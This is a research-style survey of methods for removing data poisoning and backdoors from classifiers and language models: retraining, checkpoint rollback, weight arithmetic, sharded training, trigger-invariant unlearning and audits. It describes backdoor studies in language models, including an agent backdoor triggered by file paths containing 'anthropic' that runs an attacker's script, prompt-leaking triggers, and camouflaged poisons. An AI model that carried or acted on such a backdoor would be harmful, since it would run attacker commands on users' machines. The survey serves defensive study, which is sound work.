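A developer can retrain a CIFAR-10 classifier in minutes, but retraining a large language model is very expensive. Developers *pretrain* such a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. They then *fine-tune* it on much smaller sets of selected examples so that it follows instructions. OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, was pretrained on about four trillion tokens. Few developers could afford to repeat that to remove a few thousand documents. How much training they can redo depends on whether the poisons entered during pretraining or fine-tuning.

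### Poisons in the fine-tuning data

If the poisons are only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can delete the flagged examples and repeat the fine-tuning, along with any later stages, from the clean pretrained model. If the developer has found every poison, this works as well as full retraining and takes much less compute. This method would have removed the "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2, which survived all six unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried.

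If some poisons remain, repeating the fine-tuning fails for the same reason that retraining does. It failed in Schoepf and Foster's tests on vision transformers.

Approximate unlearning can also save less computation here. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a repair for models that summarise text, using gradient ascent on the flagged examples at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Every ten steps, the developer tests the model on 500 clean examples and restores the previous saved weights if its score has dropped below 95% of the original. The repair reportedly takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card for about 1,000 flagged examples. It is unclear how this was calculated, because 50 steps of 16 examples would cover only 800 examples, but the figure given in the paper is about 50,000 updates. The time is worth comparing with that needed to repeat the fine-tuning, which carries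 no risk of damaging the model.

### Whether fine-tuning removes pretraining poisons

Developers normally fine-tune a model after pretraining, which might erase what it learned from poisoned web pages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this by pretraining poisoned language models from scratch. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to seven billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned chats between a user and an assistant made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of good answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

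They tried four attacks, and three of them survived:

- A trigger that makes the model produce gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. This attack also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisons.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at the smallest size.
- Poisons that promote a false belief or a product, without any trigger, shifted the models' preferences. One model claimed that California is larger than Texas.
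- A trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably reduce its safety, although it often made the answers incoherent.

The team suggests that its models may have been too weak to learn the last behaviour. Another possible reason is that the clean data included many harmful requests with safe answers, which contradict this attack more directly than they contradict the other attacks. The label swap on cats and dogs had also faded as correct examples came to outnumber wrong ones.

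Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later tested longer fine-tuning and a more dangerous behaviour. They built agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger is a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other is any file path containing "anthropic", so an ordinary request on a machine at the AI company Anthropic could set off the attack.

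The team pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisons. They then fine-tuned them on clean data in three stages, using example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The table shows the share of triggered requests for which the final agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
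|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the file path and the largest model, the figure was 92.0% after the first stage and 91.3% after the second, so the later stages had almost no effect. Because the test allows 32 attempts, the attack could score 92.7% even if each attempt succeeded only about 8% of the time. But an agent in regular use would also give an attacker many attempts.

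The results depended on how the poisons were written. The figures above are for documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note that a certain path now requires the attacker's command. When the poisons were sample conversations instead, the largest model scored 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response but do not correct a belief about what a path requires.

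Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their average score on general benchmarks after pretraining was within a point of a clean model's. Developers therefore cannot rely on normal fine-tuning to remove pretraining poisons. The attack's success rate rose with model size in every configuration, but the largest model tested is far smaller than commercial ones.

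### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If they know when the poisons first appeared, they can go back to the last checkpoint before that and repeat the rest of the training on clean data. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this as its standard of exact unlearning for models of computer-controlled equipment. The amount of retraining is the number of repeated epochs times the number of batches in each. If the poisons arrived in the last tenth of pretraining, the developer avoids repeating about 90% of pretraining but must also repeat the fine-tuning.

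When poisons are scattered at random through the training data, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the first one avoids almost no retraining. With n poisons, the first appears on average after 1/(n + 1) of the run. In Hu and colleagues' smallest attack, which used 2,500 poisoned documents, that is 0.04% of the way through pretraining.

Retraining from an earlier checkpoint also works less well if the developer hasn't found all the poisons. Suppose the developer has flagged 100 of those 2,500 poisoned documents and goes back to just before the first flagged one, about 1% of the way through training. By then the model will already have trained on about 24 unfound poisons, and the repeated training will include nearly 2,400 more. If all the poisons came from one website, the developer may be able to avoid this by going back to before the site's first document and leaving out everything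 from the site. This excludes the unfound poisons, along with some clean text.

### Subtracting what the poisons taught

A developer can also use a checkpoint without repeating the training that followed it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call their method Model State Arithmetic:

1. Take a checkpoint with weights θ₀, saved before the model saw the flagged documents.
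2. Train it on the flagged documents alone, which gives the weights θ₁.
3. Subtract the change from the final model, using a factor a to control the size of the correction:

   θ_new = θ_final − a(θ₁ − θ₀)

The developer can also train the checkpoint on an equally large sample of retained documents and add the resulting change in weights to the final model. The computation depends on the number of flagged documents, so it doesn't grow with the size of the pretraining data.

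In one test that resembles poisoning, the team trained models on documents with false information about well-known people and other subjects, which made the models lose correct knowledge they already had. The flagged set included all the false documents. The table gives accuracy on 1,051 questions about these subjects. The "vector from the final model" method uses the final weights in place of θ₀.

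| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the false documents | 64.80% | 49.76% |
| Misinformed model | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| Model State Arithmetic, checkpoint just before the documents | 63.95% | 47.80% |
| Model State Arithmetic, much older checkpoint | 59.40% | 45.67% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 48.45% | 34.73% |
| Vector from the final model | 44.50% | 38.47% |

With the closest checkpoint, the method recovered 96% of the lost accuracy on Llama and 84% on OLMo. With the older OLMo checkpoint, from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, it still recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Old checkpoints worked less well on a different task, forgetting facts about fictional authors. Even with the best checkpoint, OLMo's answers about those authors matched those of the model never trained on these facts only 45% of the time.

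In most of these tests, the unwanted documents came at the very end of training. The method also worked on a one-billion-parameter model when 20 million tokens of ordinary web text followed them, but trillions of tokens might follow an early poison. If the poisons are scattered through pretraining, any checkpoint saved before the first one will have learned almost nothing.

Rezaei and colleagues did not test partial detection. Their method never trains the final model on the contaminated retained set, so undetected poisons should do less harm than in retraining. For a backdoor, correcting for the flagged poisons might also correct for the undetected ones, since they share a trigger. False claims about different people have less in common, so flagging half of them might correct only half the damage.

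### Training in separate shards

A developer who expects deletions can plan for them before training. The best-known scheme is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe how it works:

1. Divide the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding its data one slice at a time. Save the weights before each new slice.
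3. To classify an input, let the models vote.
4. To delete an example, find the model that trained on it, go back to the weights saved before its slice, and continue without it.

With S shards and R slices in each, deleting one example is up to S(R + 1)/2 times faster than retraining everything. The speedup shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the scheme was 4.63 times faster for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets.

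For 39 deletions from ImageNet, the scheme was only 1.36 times faster. Top-five accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had seen too few images of each class. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the drop to about two points, but the scheme would not cover that network's pretraining data, so retraining a shard would not remove the effect of any poison in it.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed the scheme for privacy and explicitly set poisoning aside. It works poorly for poisoning because there are usually many poisoned examples to remove. In the airplane example, the 100 flagged images would almost certainly be spread across all 20 shards, about five in each, so the developer would have to retrain every model. Slicing would save only about 5% of the work, because one of the five usually falls in an early slice, and the developer could reuse only the training done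 before that slice, which covers little data.

The 400 unfound poisons would also be spread across the shards, about 20 in each. They would make up 0.8% of every shard, the same share as in the whole retained set, so most of the models might learn the backdoor again and outvote any that didn't. If all the poisons were in one shard, the other 19 models could outvote the poisoned one even before any repair. A developer could aim for this by putting all the data from each source in the same shard, but an attacker who uses many sources would defeat it.

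For a large language model, the scheme would also require running every shard's model for each answer. A developer who has already trained one model on all the data can't apply the scheme afterwards.

### Isolating the backdoor as a direction in the weights

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called TBAR for developers who have no clean checkpoint to go back to. TBAR assumes that the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities correspond to separate directions in the weights, so that moving along one hardly affects the other.

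To find the backdoor's direction, the developer deliberately makes the backdoor stronger. If θ_b is the poisoned model, the developer fine-tunes it on images that have the trigger and the attacker's label, which gives θ_t. The difference between the two is the direction to remove:

θ_new = θ_b − a(θ_t − θ_b)

The developer tries different values of a on validation data to find one that removes the backdoor and keeps ordinary accuracy.

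With only one step of fine-tuning, TBAR would be the same as one step of gradient ascent. TBAR's fine-tuning reduces an error that cannot fall below zero, so the changes to the model become smaller as training continues, and the developer decides afterwards how far to move in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent increases the error, which has no upper limit. In the team's tests, gradient ascent did as well as TBAR after one or two epochs, but then its accuracy often fell sharply.

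The main experiments used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can classify an image by choosing the best caption. The smaller version has about 150 million weights. The team planted backdoors by fine-tuning CLIP on 500,000 image–caption pairs, some of them poisoned. The triggers were a patch, noise over the whole image, and a slight warping.

The team knew the trigger and used 1,500 new images stamped with it, so the developer does not need to find any particular share of the original poisons. Using more images did not clearly improve the results. The method also never trains on the retained set, so undetected poisons with the same trigger cannot restore the backdoor during the repair.

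When the trigger is unknown, the developer must first reconstruct it from the model. The team used an existing detector, DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent all images containing it similarly. They added this pattern to clean images and used the class the model predicted as the attacker's label.

The table gives the poison success rate for each trigger on the smaller CLIP model. CleanCLIP, an earlier defence, fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs.

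| Method | Patch | Noise | Warping | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.48% | 99.67% | 93.12% | 61.3–61.7% |
| CleanCLIP | 4.11% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 51.0–51.4% |
| Gradient ascent, trigger known | 7.95% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 58.7–59.9% |
| TBAR, trigger known | 0.38% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 59.3–60.5% |
| Gradient ascent, trigger reconstructed | 8.30% | 76.40% | 35.67% | 56.9–60.4% |
| TBAR, trigger reconstructed | 0.33% | 0.90% | 0.64% | 55.6–60.3% |

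Gradient ascent nearly matched TBAR when the trigger was known, and TBAR's main advantage came when the trigger was only approximate. On a larger CLIP model (about 430 million weights), TBAR with a reconstructed trigger kept more ordinary accuracy but left the patch with a 15.28% success rate. The reconstruction failed completely against BadCLIP, a patch designed for these models. Given BadCLIP's true trigger, TBAR reduced the patch's success rate on the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%.

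A direction calculated on one model also worked on others with the same trigger. The team calculated the direction for the patch trigger on a model fine-tuned on ImageNet and subtracted it from a CIFAR-100 model. The attack's success rate fell from 99.93% to 0.02%, and ordinary accuracy fell by about four points. For the noise trigger on a dataset of scenes, accuracy fell by 12 points.

In every experiment, the team added the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean CLIP model, so the results don't show that TBAR can remove a backdoor learned from the original pretraining data. Before the attack, the smaller model had an ordinary accuracy of 63.34%, higher than after any of the repairs in the table. A developer who still had that model should go back to it, so TBAR is more useful to someone who has downloaded a poisoned model and cannot get the clean one.

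The results also seem to conflict with Rezaei and colleagues' finding that a vector from the final model corrected almost none of the misinformation. The type of damage may explain the difference, since a backdoor is one simple association, while the false documents contained many separate claims, which may not share a direction. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested only backdoors, so it is unclear how far their method extends to other poisons.

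### Trigger shifting

Gradient ascent often gives a backdoor a new target instead of removing it, an effect called trigger shifting. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* derives this from the gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the attacker's label.

A classifier calculates a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of that class, and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose a model sorts news into four topics, and a trigger word makes it label a business story as sport. The model gives the story a 97% probability of being sport, 2% world news, 0.9% business and 0.1% science. Gradient ascent then raises the score for world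 news more than twice as fast as the score for business. The calculation doesn't use the true topic, so triggered business stories may end up labelled as world news.

The method that the paper proposes, TICU, instead trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. It takes clean texts, adds the suspected trigger to a copy of each, and minimises a sum of four terms:

- the error on the clean texts
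- the difference between the predicted probabilities for the two copies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions
- the difference between the model's internal representations of the two copies
- the distance between the new weights and the poisoned model's weights.

The team tested TICU on two smaller language models, DistilBERT (66 million weights) and BERT (110 million), and on three models with about seven billion weights each: LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2. For the larger models, the team trained only about 20 million added weights. The tasks were judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. The attacker inserted triggers into 10% of the training texts outside the target class, using rare words, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure.

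The team used a clustering method called CUBE to flag suspicious texts, then estimated the trigger from what those texts had in common, so the developer did not need to know the poisons. They did not measure the precision or recall of the flagged sets, so the results can't be placed at a particular value of α. The results also don't show how much better TICU would do with a perfectly known trigger.

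The main measure was accuracy on texts with the trigger, compared with a model retrained on clean data. In 30 of 45 combinations of model, task and trigger, TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best alternative did. The alternatives were gradient ascent, a more stable version of it, and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). Plain gradient ascent was never the best of the three.

LLaMA-2's results on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger show why the choice of measure matters. The attacker wanted negative reviews classified as positive.

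| | Negative reviews called positive | Accuracy on all triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 6.0% | 66.9% |
| TICU | 20.0% | 79.4% |
| Retraining on clean data | – | 79.0% |

NPO has a much better poison success rate, but its overall accuracy is so low that the model must have classified about 60% of the triggered positive reviews as negative, assuming roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The trigger now made the model favor the opposite label. NPO's accuracy also varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so this reversal may have occurred in only some of them.

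TICU had a lower poison success rate than the best alternative in fewer than half of the 45 settings. Its worst result was on Mistral, where it correctly classified 46.8% of news stories with the unusual sentence structure, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. Removing the last of its four terms greatly increased the poison success rate, from 9% to 41% in one case. This is surprising, because that term keeps the weights close to those of the poisoned model.

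TICU may not save computation either. The poisons were in fine-tuning sets of at most 8,000 texts, and the team trained the poisoned models for five epochs but ran TICU for ten. A developer who still had the pretrained model could probably fine-tune it again on clean data in less time. TICU is a better choice if the developer has only the poisoned model, or if the remaining fine-tuning data contains many undetected poisons. Those poisons could also weaken TICU, though, because some of them might be in the texts it uses as clean data.

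### When a repaired model is trained again

Users often fine-tune a pretrained model, which could bring back a backdoor that a repair had only suppressed. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on models that three existing defences had repaired. After a few epochs of fine-tuning on data containing a few poisons, the poison success rate rose above 80% in most cases. The same fine-tuning mostly failed to implant the backdoor in clean models, so the repaired ones must have kept some trace of it. A developer who publishes a repaired model should therefore test how quickly it relearns the attack from a few poisons, compared with a clean model of the same kind.

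Researchers planted the poisons in all of these experiments and knew exactly what they had added. None of the papers is a developer's account of correcting a released model after finding contaminated training data.

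## How many poisons must be found

In different experiments, between 5% and 100% of the poisons had to be found before the attack stopped working, and some attacks still worked after every poison was flagged. The required share depends on the attack and the removal method, and for retraining it also depends on how many poisons the attacker planted.

### The cases side by side

An asterisk marks results that are not directly comparable with the first two rows, which share the same data, network and random sampling of poisons.

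| Attack | Removal method | Share found when the attack stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch, 500 poisons | Retraining | Above 80% | Goel and colleagues |
| White patch, 500 poisons | Selective Synaptic Dampening | 10%, the lowest tested | Goel and colleagues |
| Cat–dog label swap* | Retraining | No threshold, gradual recovery | Goel and colleagues |
| Backdoor, 100 poisons* | RELOAD | 10% | *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* |
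| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10* | Retraining | 100% | *Δ-Influence* |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10* | Retraining | 19% | *Δ-Influence* |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100* | Retraining | 62% | *Δ-Influence* |
| Label swaps on graphs* | Cognac | 5% | Kolipaka and colleagues |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10* | Fine-tuning, Scrub and other approximate methods | Not even at 100% | Pawelczyk and colleagues |

The cat–dog swap involved ten times as many bad labels as the white patch. In the three rows from *Δ-Influence*, a detector chose the flagged set, and the developer also deleted thousands of clean images. The 100% for the frequency trigger is the share that the detector found, so a smaller share might have been enough. Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy at 5%, but its settings were chosen using correct labels, which few developers would have.

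The experiments also measure success differently. The rows from *Δ-Influence* use the poison success rate, while Goel et al. and Kolipaka et al. measured how much accuracy the models recovered.

### A simple model of retraining

Suppose that all the poisons are interchangeable and that k of them are enough to plant the attack. If the attacker planted N poisons and the developer found a fraction α, the number left in the retained set is (1 − α)N. Retraining removes the attack only if that number is below k, which means

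α > 1 − k/N

With 500 poisons and k = 100, the developer must find more than 80% of them. With 1,000 poisons the threshold is 90%, and with 5,000 it is 98%. Doubling the number of poisons halves the share that the developer can safely miss.

The white-patch experiments allow a partial check of the model. With k = 100, it predicts thresholds of 0%, 80% and 90% for Goel and colleagues' attacks with 100, 500 and 1,000 stamped images. The estimate of k came from the 500-image attack, so only the other two can test the model. The 1,000-image attack fits, since retraining still failed when 80% of the poisons had been found and 200 were left. Whether the 100-image attack fits is unclear, because Goel and colleagues describe its results as consistent with those of the larger attacks but omit it from their list of cases in which retraining did poorly at 80% or below.

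Schoepf and Foster repeated these experiments, and their results provide another check. Retraining averaged 41%, against 18% for the poisoned models and 100% for a clean one. If retraining repairs the model completely when fewer than k poisons are left and does nothing otherwise, the average score over the three attack sizes and ten levels of α should be about 54% if k is 100, and about 43% if k is between 51 and 60. If retraining instead needed more than 80% of the poisons to be found, whatever the size of the attack, the average would be 34%. The observed 41% therefore fits best with a k of around 50 or 60, which would mean that about 45%, 89% and 94% of the poisons must be found for the three attack sizes, from smallest to largest.

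This is only a rough fit. The average combines two datasets and two networks, and a gradual recovery could produce the same figure as a sudden one. A gradual recovery is quite possible, because *Δ-Influence* reports that the patch's poison success rate was related to how many poisons each detector had found.

The value of k also depends on the trigger and the network. On CIFAR-100, *Δ-Influence* used 125 poisons for the frequency trigger but needed 350 for the patch to be effective. There, k is at most 125 for the frequency trigger and probably between 125 and 350 for the patch. If the attacker planted 500 of either, the developer would have to find at least 75% of the frequency poisons but probably only 30% to 75% of the patch poisons. A trigger that works with few poisons also survives when few are left, which may be why Li and colleagues found the patch easier to remove.

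### Language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that k, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs, hardly grows with the amount of training data. If k grew in proportion to the data, large language models would be hard to poison and comparatively easy to repair. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase.

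The team measured the attack by how much it increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text that a model wrote after the trigger. An increase of 50 made the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisons, the increase was above 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisons, the attack failed. The 250 poisons made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the model with 13 billion.

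Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. The clean text may also do little to weaken the attack because, like the clean images in the white-patch experiments, it doesn't contain the trigger.

The same pattern appeared with another behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. The team continued pretraining a model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisons from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisons the model was trained on. The attack needed somewhat more poisons when they were packed into fewer training batches, perhaps because the model then took fewer learning steps on poisoned text.

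These results put k for the gibberish attack between 101 and 250. The next table applies the model to that range as an illustration, because nobody has deleted some of the poisons from these training sets and pretrained again.

| Poisons planted | Share to find if k = 250 | Share to find if k = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Any one poison | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

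An attacker may be able to plant far more than 250 poisons. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text an attacker adds to a web page, such as a comment, has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data after every stage of collection and filtering. An attacker who reached a million pages would place about 1,300 poisons in the training data, and the developer would have to find between 81% and 92% of them.

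In fine-tuning too, an attack's success depends more on the number of poisons than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisons that taught it to comply after a trigger. A given number of poisons worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious command. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisons, whatever their share of the data.

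The number of poisons needed therefore varies with the behaviour, and 250 is not a general constant. Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and measured most of them straight after poisoning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and their pretraining attacks did not survive later fine-tuning in a test. An attacker who wants the behaviour to last until release may need many more poisons, which would lower the share that the developer has to find.

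Hu and colleagues tested a more demanding attack on the agents they built, using the rare-string trigger on their largest model with progressively fewer poisons. They again allowed 32 attempts at each request when measuring success. The last column gives the share of the full attack's poisons that a developer would have to find to leave that many.

| Poisoned documents | Attack success | Equivalent share found |
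|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 0.8% | 90% |
| 2,500 | 1.4% | 99.5% |

Finding 90% of the poisons would have removed most of this attack's effect, but even finding 99.5% would not have eliminated it. The attack's success drops sharply and then leaves a small remainder, so there is no clear k. Each row comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the higher success with fewer poisons to chance. They did not repeat the test for the file-path trigger, which was far more successful at full strength and might require finding a much larger share of the poisons.

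### Where the model fails

Witches' Brew contradicts the assumption that poisons are interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed with 403 poisons left and succeeded with a different 97, so no single k fits both results. Under a better model, each poison would have a weight for its contribution to the attack, and the developer would have to bring the total remaining weight below a threshold. If a few poisons carry most of the weight, α can be low if the developer finds them but very high otherwise.

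A weighted model would also explain why a developer can't apply a threshold from a random sample to a detector's flagged set. In a random sample, the share of the total weight found about equals the share of poisons found. A detector may find the heaviest poisons first, as the influence-based one seems to have done, or it may miss those same poisons.

Label swaps have no threshold because the harm depends on the share of wrong labels in each class, not on their number. In the cat–dog experiment, that share after deletion is

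(1 − α) / (2 − α)

Having ten times as many images in each class would not change the share, but having ten times as many poisons would raise a backdoor's threshold.

In Goel and colleagues' benchmark, small label swaps had no clear effect on how models classified unseen images. The smallest swaps on CIFAR-10 involved 1% or 2% of the training data (500 to 1,000 images). Finding 80% to 90% of the 5,000 wrong labels would leave about that many, so the remaining errors might not visibly harm classification of new images.

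Dampening doesn't train on the remaining poisons, so the size of the flagged set should matter more than α. A developer who inspects a tenth of the data finds about 50 of 500 poisons, or 100 of 1,000. Retraining works less well in the second case because 900 poisons remain instead of 450. Dampening may work slightly better because the developer has more examples, at least until the poisons make up so much of the data that their weights no longer stand out.

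### When deleting examples activates an attack

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack in which finding and removing more of the altered data can do harm, contrary to the simple model. The attacker adds two groups of altered images to the training data. The first group, the poisons, pushes the model towards a wrong answer on one target image. The second group, the camouflage, pushes it back towards the right answer. A model trained on both groups classifies the target correctly, but if the developer deletes only the camouflage and retrains, the poisons take effect.

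In their example, a social media platform uses a classifier to block unsuitable pictures. An attacker wants the classifier to pass a damaging picture of a politician as safe, but not until just before an election. The attacker plants both the poison and the camouflage images well in advance. When the election is near, the attacker asks the platform to delete the camouflage images, as privacy law may allow, and the attack takes effect once the platform retrains without them.

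A simplified classifier shows how the groups cancel out. Suppose there are two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and the loss on an image x is −y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's output. A poison labelled 1 adds −f(x) to the total loss, and a copy of it labelled −1 adds f(x). These terms sum to zero, so the model trains as if neither image existed. Deleting only the copy leaves the −f(x) term, and the poison starts to influence the model.

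Copies with opposite labels would be easy to notice, so for neural networks Di and colleagues used the Witches' Brew method to make both the poison and camouflage images, changing the pixels only faintly and keeping the labels correct. The camouflage images come from the target's true class, and their combined gradient points in the direction that would correct the model's answer on the target.

The team tested six networks on CIFAR-10, with each group making up 0.6% of the training data, or about 300 images. They counted the camouflage as successful if it restored the right answer where the poisons alone had caused a wrong one. It succeeded at least 70% of the time on four of the networks and about 30% of the time on the other two. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed at any stage, so the developer would not have noticed the attack through routine validation.

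Results on larger images were weaker. On Imagenette, the poisons fooled a ResNet-18 in 40% of trials, and the camouflage hid the attack in half of those, so the full attack worked about 20% of the time. Each setting had only a few trials. Di and colleagues argue that an attack with a low success rate is still a threat, because the attacker can try several versions privately and use one that works.

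The attack also succeeded against the one approximate unlearning method that Di and colleagues had the resources to test. They expect it to work on any method that closely imitates retraining, because the retrained model itself makes the mistake.

This attack was designed for deletion requests, but a detector could also trigger it. Suppose the detector flags all 300 camouflage images and none of the 300 poisons. Deleting the flagged images removes half of the altered images but leaves the model worse than if nobody had acted. Deleting a random sample of the altered images is less dangerous, because it should remove similar numbers from each group and leave them roughly in balance. The two groups also had similar internal representations in the team's tests. This makes them hard to detect, but it also means a detector based on those representations may be unable to separate one group from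 the other.

An attacker could make this failure more likely by making the camouflage easier to find than the poisons. Di and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that defences against Witches' Brew, such as Yang and colleagues' method of dropping images with isolated gradients, may also work against camouflaged poisons. A developer could use one of those defences while retraining, instead of relying on the flagged set alone.

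### Estimating the share found

To use the formula α > 1 − k/N, a developer needs an estimate of N. The most direct way to get one is an audit in which people inspect a random sample of the training data. A 1% audit finds about 1% of the poisons, so dividing the number found by 0.01 gives an estimate of N. Goel and colleagues see this kind of careful monitoring as a practical source of flagged poisons.

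Suppose the developer in the airplane example inspects 500 of the 50,000 images and finds five with the white patch, which gives an estimate of 500 poisons in total. Because the count is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 160 to 1,170. If k is 55, retraining might require finding anywhere from 66% to 95% of the poisons. The developer now has an estimate of the attack's scale, but α is still only 1%, far below either figure.

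An audit can also miss a working attack. If only 100 images are stamped, a 1% audit has a 37% chance of finding none of them.

Audits are more useful for checking a detector. Suppose a detector has flagged part of the training data, and staff then inspect a random 5,000 of the 50,000 training images without knowing which ones it flagged. They find 50 stamped images, of which the detector had flagged 40. The detector's estimated recall is therefore 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. If there are 500 poisons in total, between 50 and 170 would still be unfound. That range includes the likely values of k, so even after an audit this large, the developer can't tell whether retraining will work.

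Higher thresholds require larger audits. To be 95% confident that a detector has found at least 99% of the poisons, the audit must find about 300 poisons, and the detector must have flagged all of them.

Auditing web text by hand soon becomes impractical. A 1% audit of the 260 billion tokens used for Souly and colleagues' largest models would cover about two billion words. At 250 words a minute, an auditor would need roughly 130,000 hours to read them and would find two or three of the 250 poisons. Software could read the text faster, but it would need a way to recognise poisons, which human auditors also find difficult with smooth triggers and Witches' Brew.

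The developer also needs an estimate of k, which an audit doesn't provide. The developer could plant known numbers of similar poisons in the training data of small models and record the number at which the attack appears. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a count measured on a small language model might also hold for a large one. However, attack success rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so an estimate of k from a small model could be too high for a large one and make the developer too confident.

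### Inferring the poisons that nobody found

A developer could train a classifier on the known poisons and use it to find the others, instead of inspecting more data by hand. In the airplane example, with 100 of 500 found, the classifier would have to find more than 300 of the other 400 to leave fewer than 100. It would also need a low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 49,500 clean images, that would be 495 images, almost as many as there are poisons.

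Goel and colleagues argue that whether this can work depends mainly on how many poisons are known, how many numbers describe each example, and how complicated the rule is that separates poisons from clean data. They cite lower bounds from learning theory on the number of examples any learning method needs in the worst case. These bounds rise with the variety of rules the method has to consider.

The simplest kind of rule multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. If the developer has 500 poisons and 500 clean images, such a rule can almost always separate them perfectly. But it could do so even if the labels "poison" and "clean" were random, because there are more weights than examples, so a perfect score on the known images is no evidence that the rule will recognise unknown ones. More clean images would help,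 but the developer would still have few known poisons.

Goel and colleagues conclude that inferring the remaining poisons may be impossible when the known set is small, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect. They consider these the realistic conditions. The bounds are for the worst case, though, and the white patch is far from the worst case. If the developer assumes that the trigger is three white pixels in fixed positions, a 32-by-32 image allows about 178 million placements, and a handful of stamped images would rule out nearly all of them. But the developer must first guess what kind of trigger to look for.

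*Δ-Influence* usually starts its search for poisons from a test image that the model gets wrong. In one experiment, Li and colleagues started instead from a known Witches' Brew poison in the training data. On CIFAR-100, this found 84% of the poisons, and retraining removed the attack. On CIFAR-10, it found only 8.4%, and the poison success rate stayed at 100%. They suggest that a poison is less strongly connected to the other poisons than the poisons are to the image they target.

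Dampening's success with a tenth of the poisons doesn't contradict the learning-theory argument, because the method doesn't need to classify unflagged images as clean or poisoned. It also starts from a model that has already learned to recognise the patch by training on all 500 stamped images. The flagged poisons only have to activate the weights that respond to the patch, which takes far fewer examples than learning to detect the patch from scratch.
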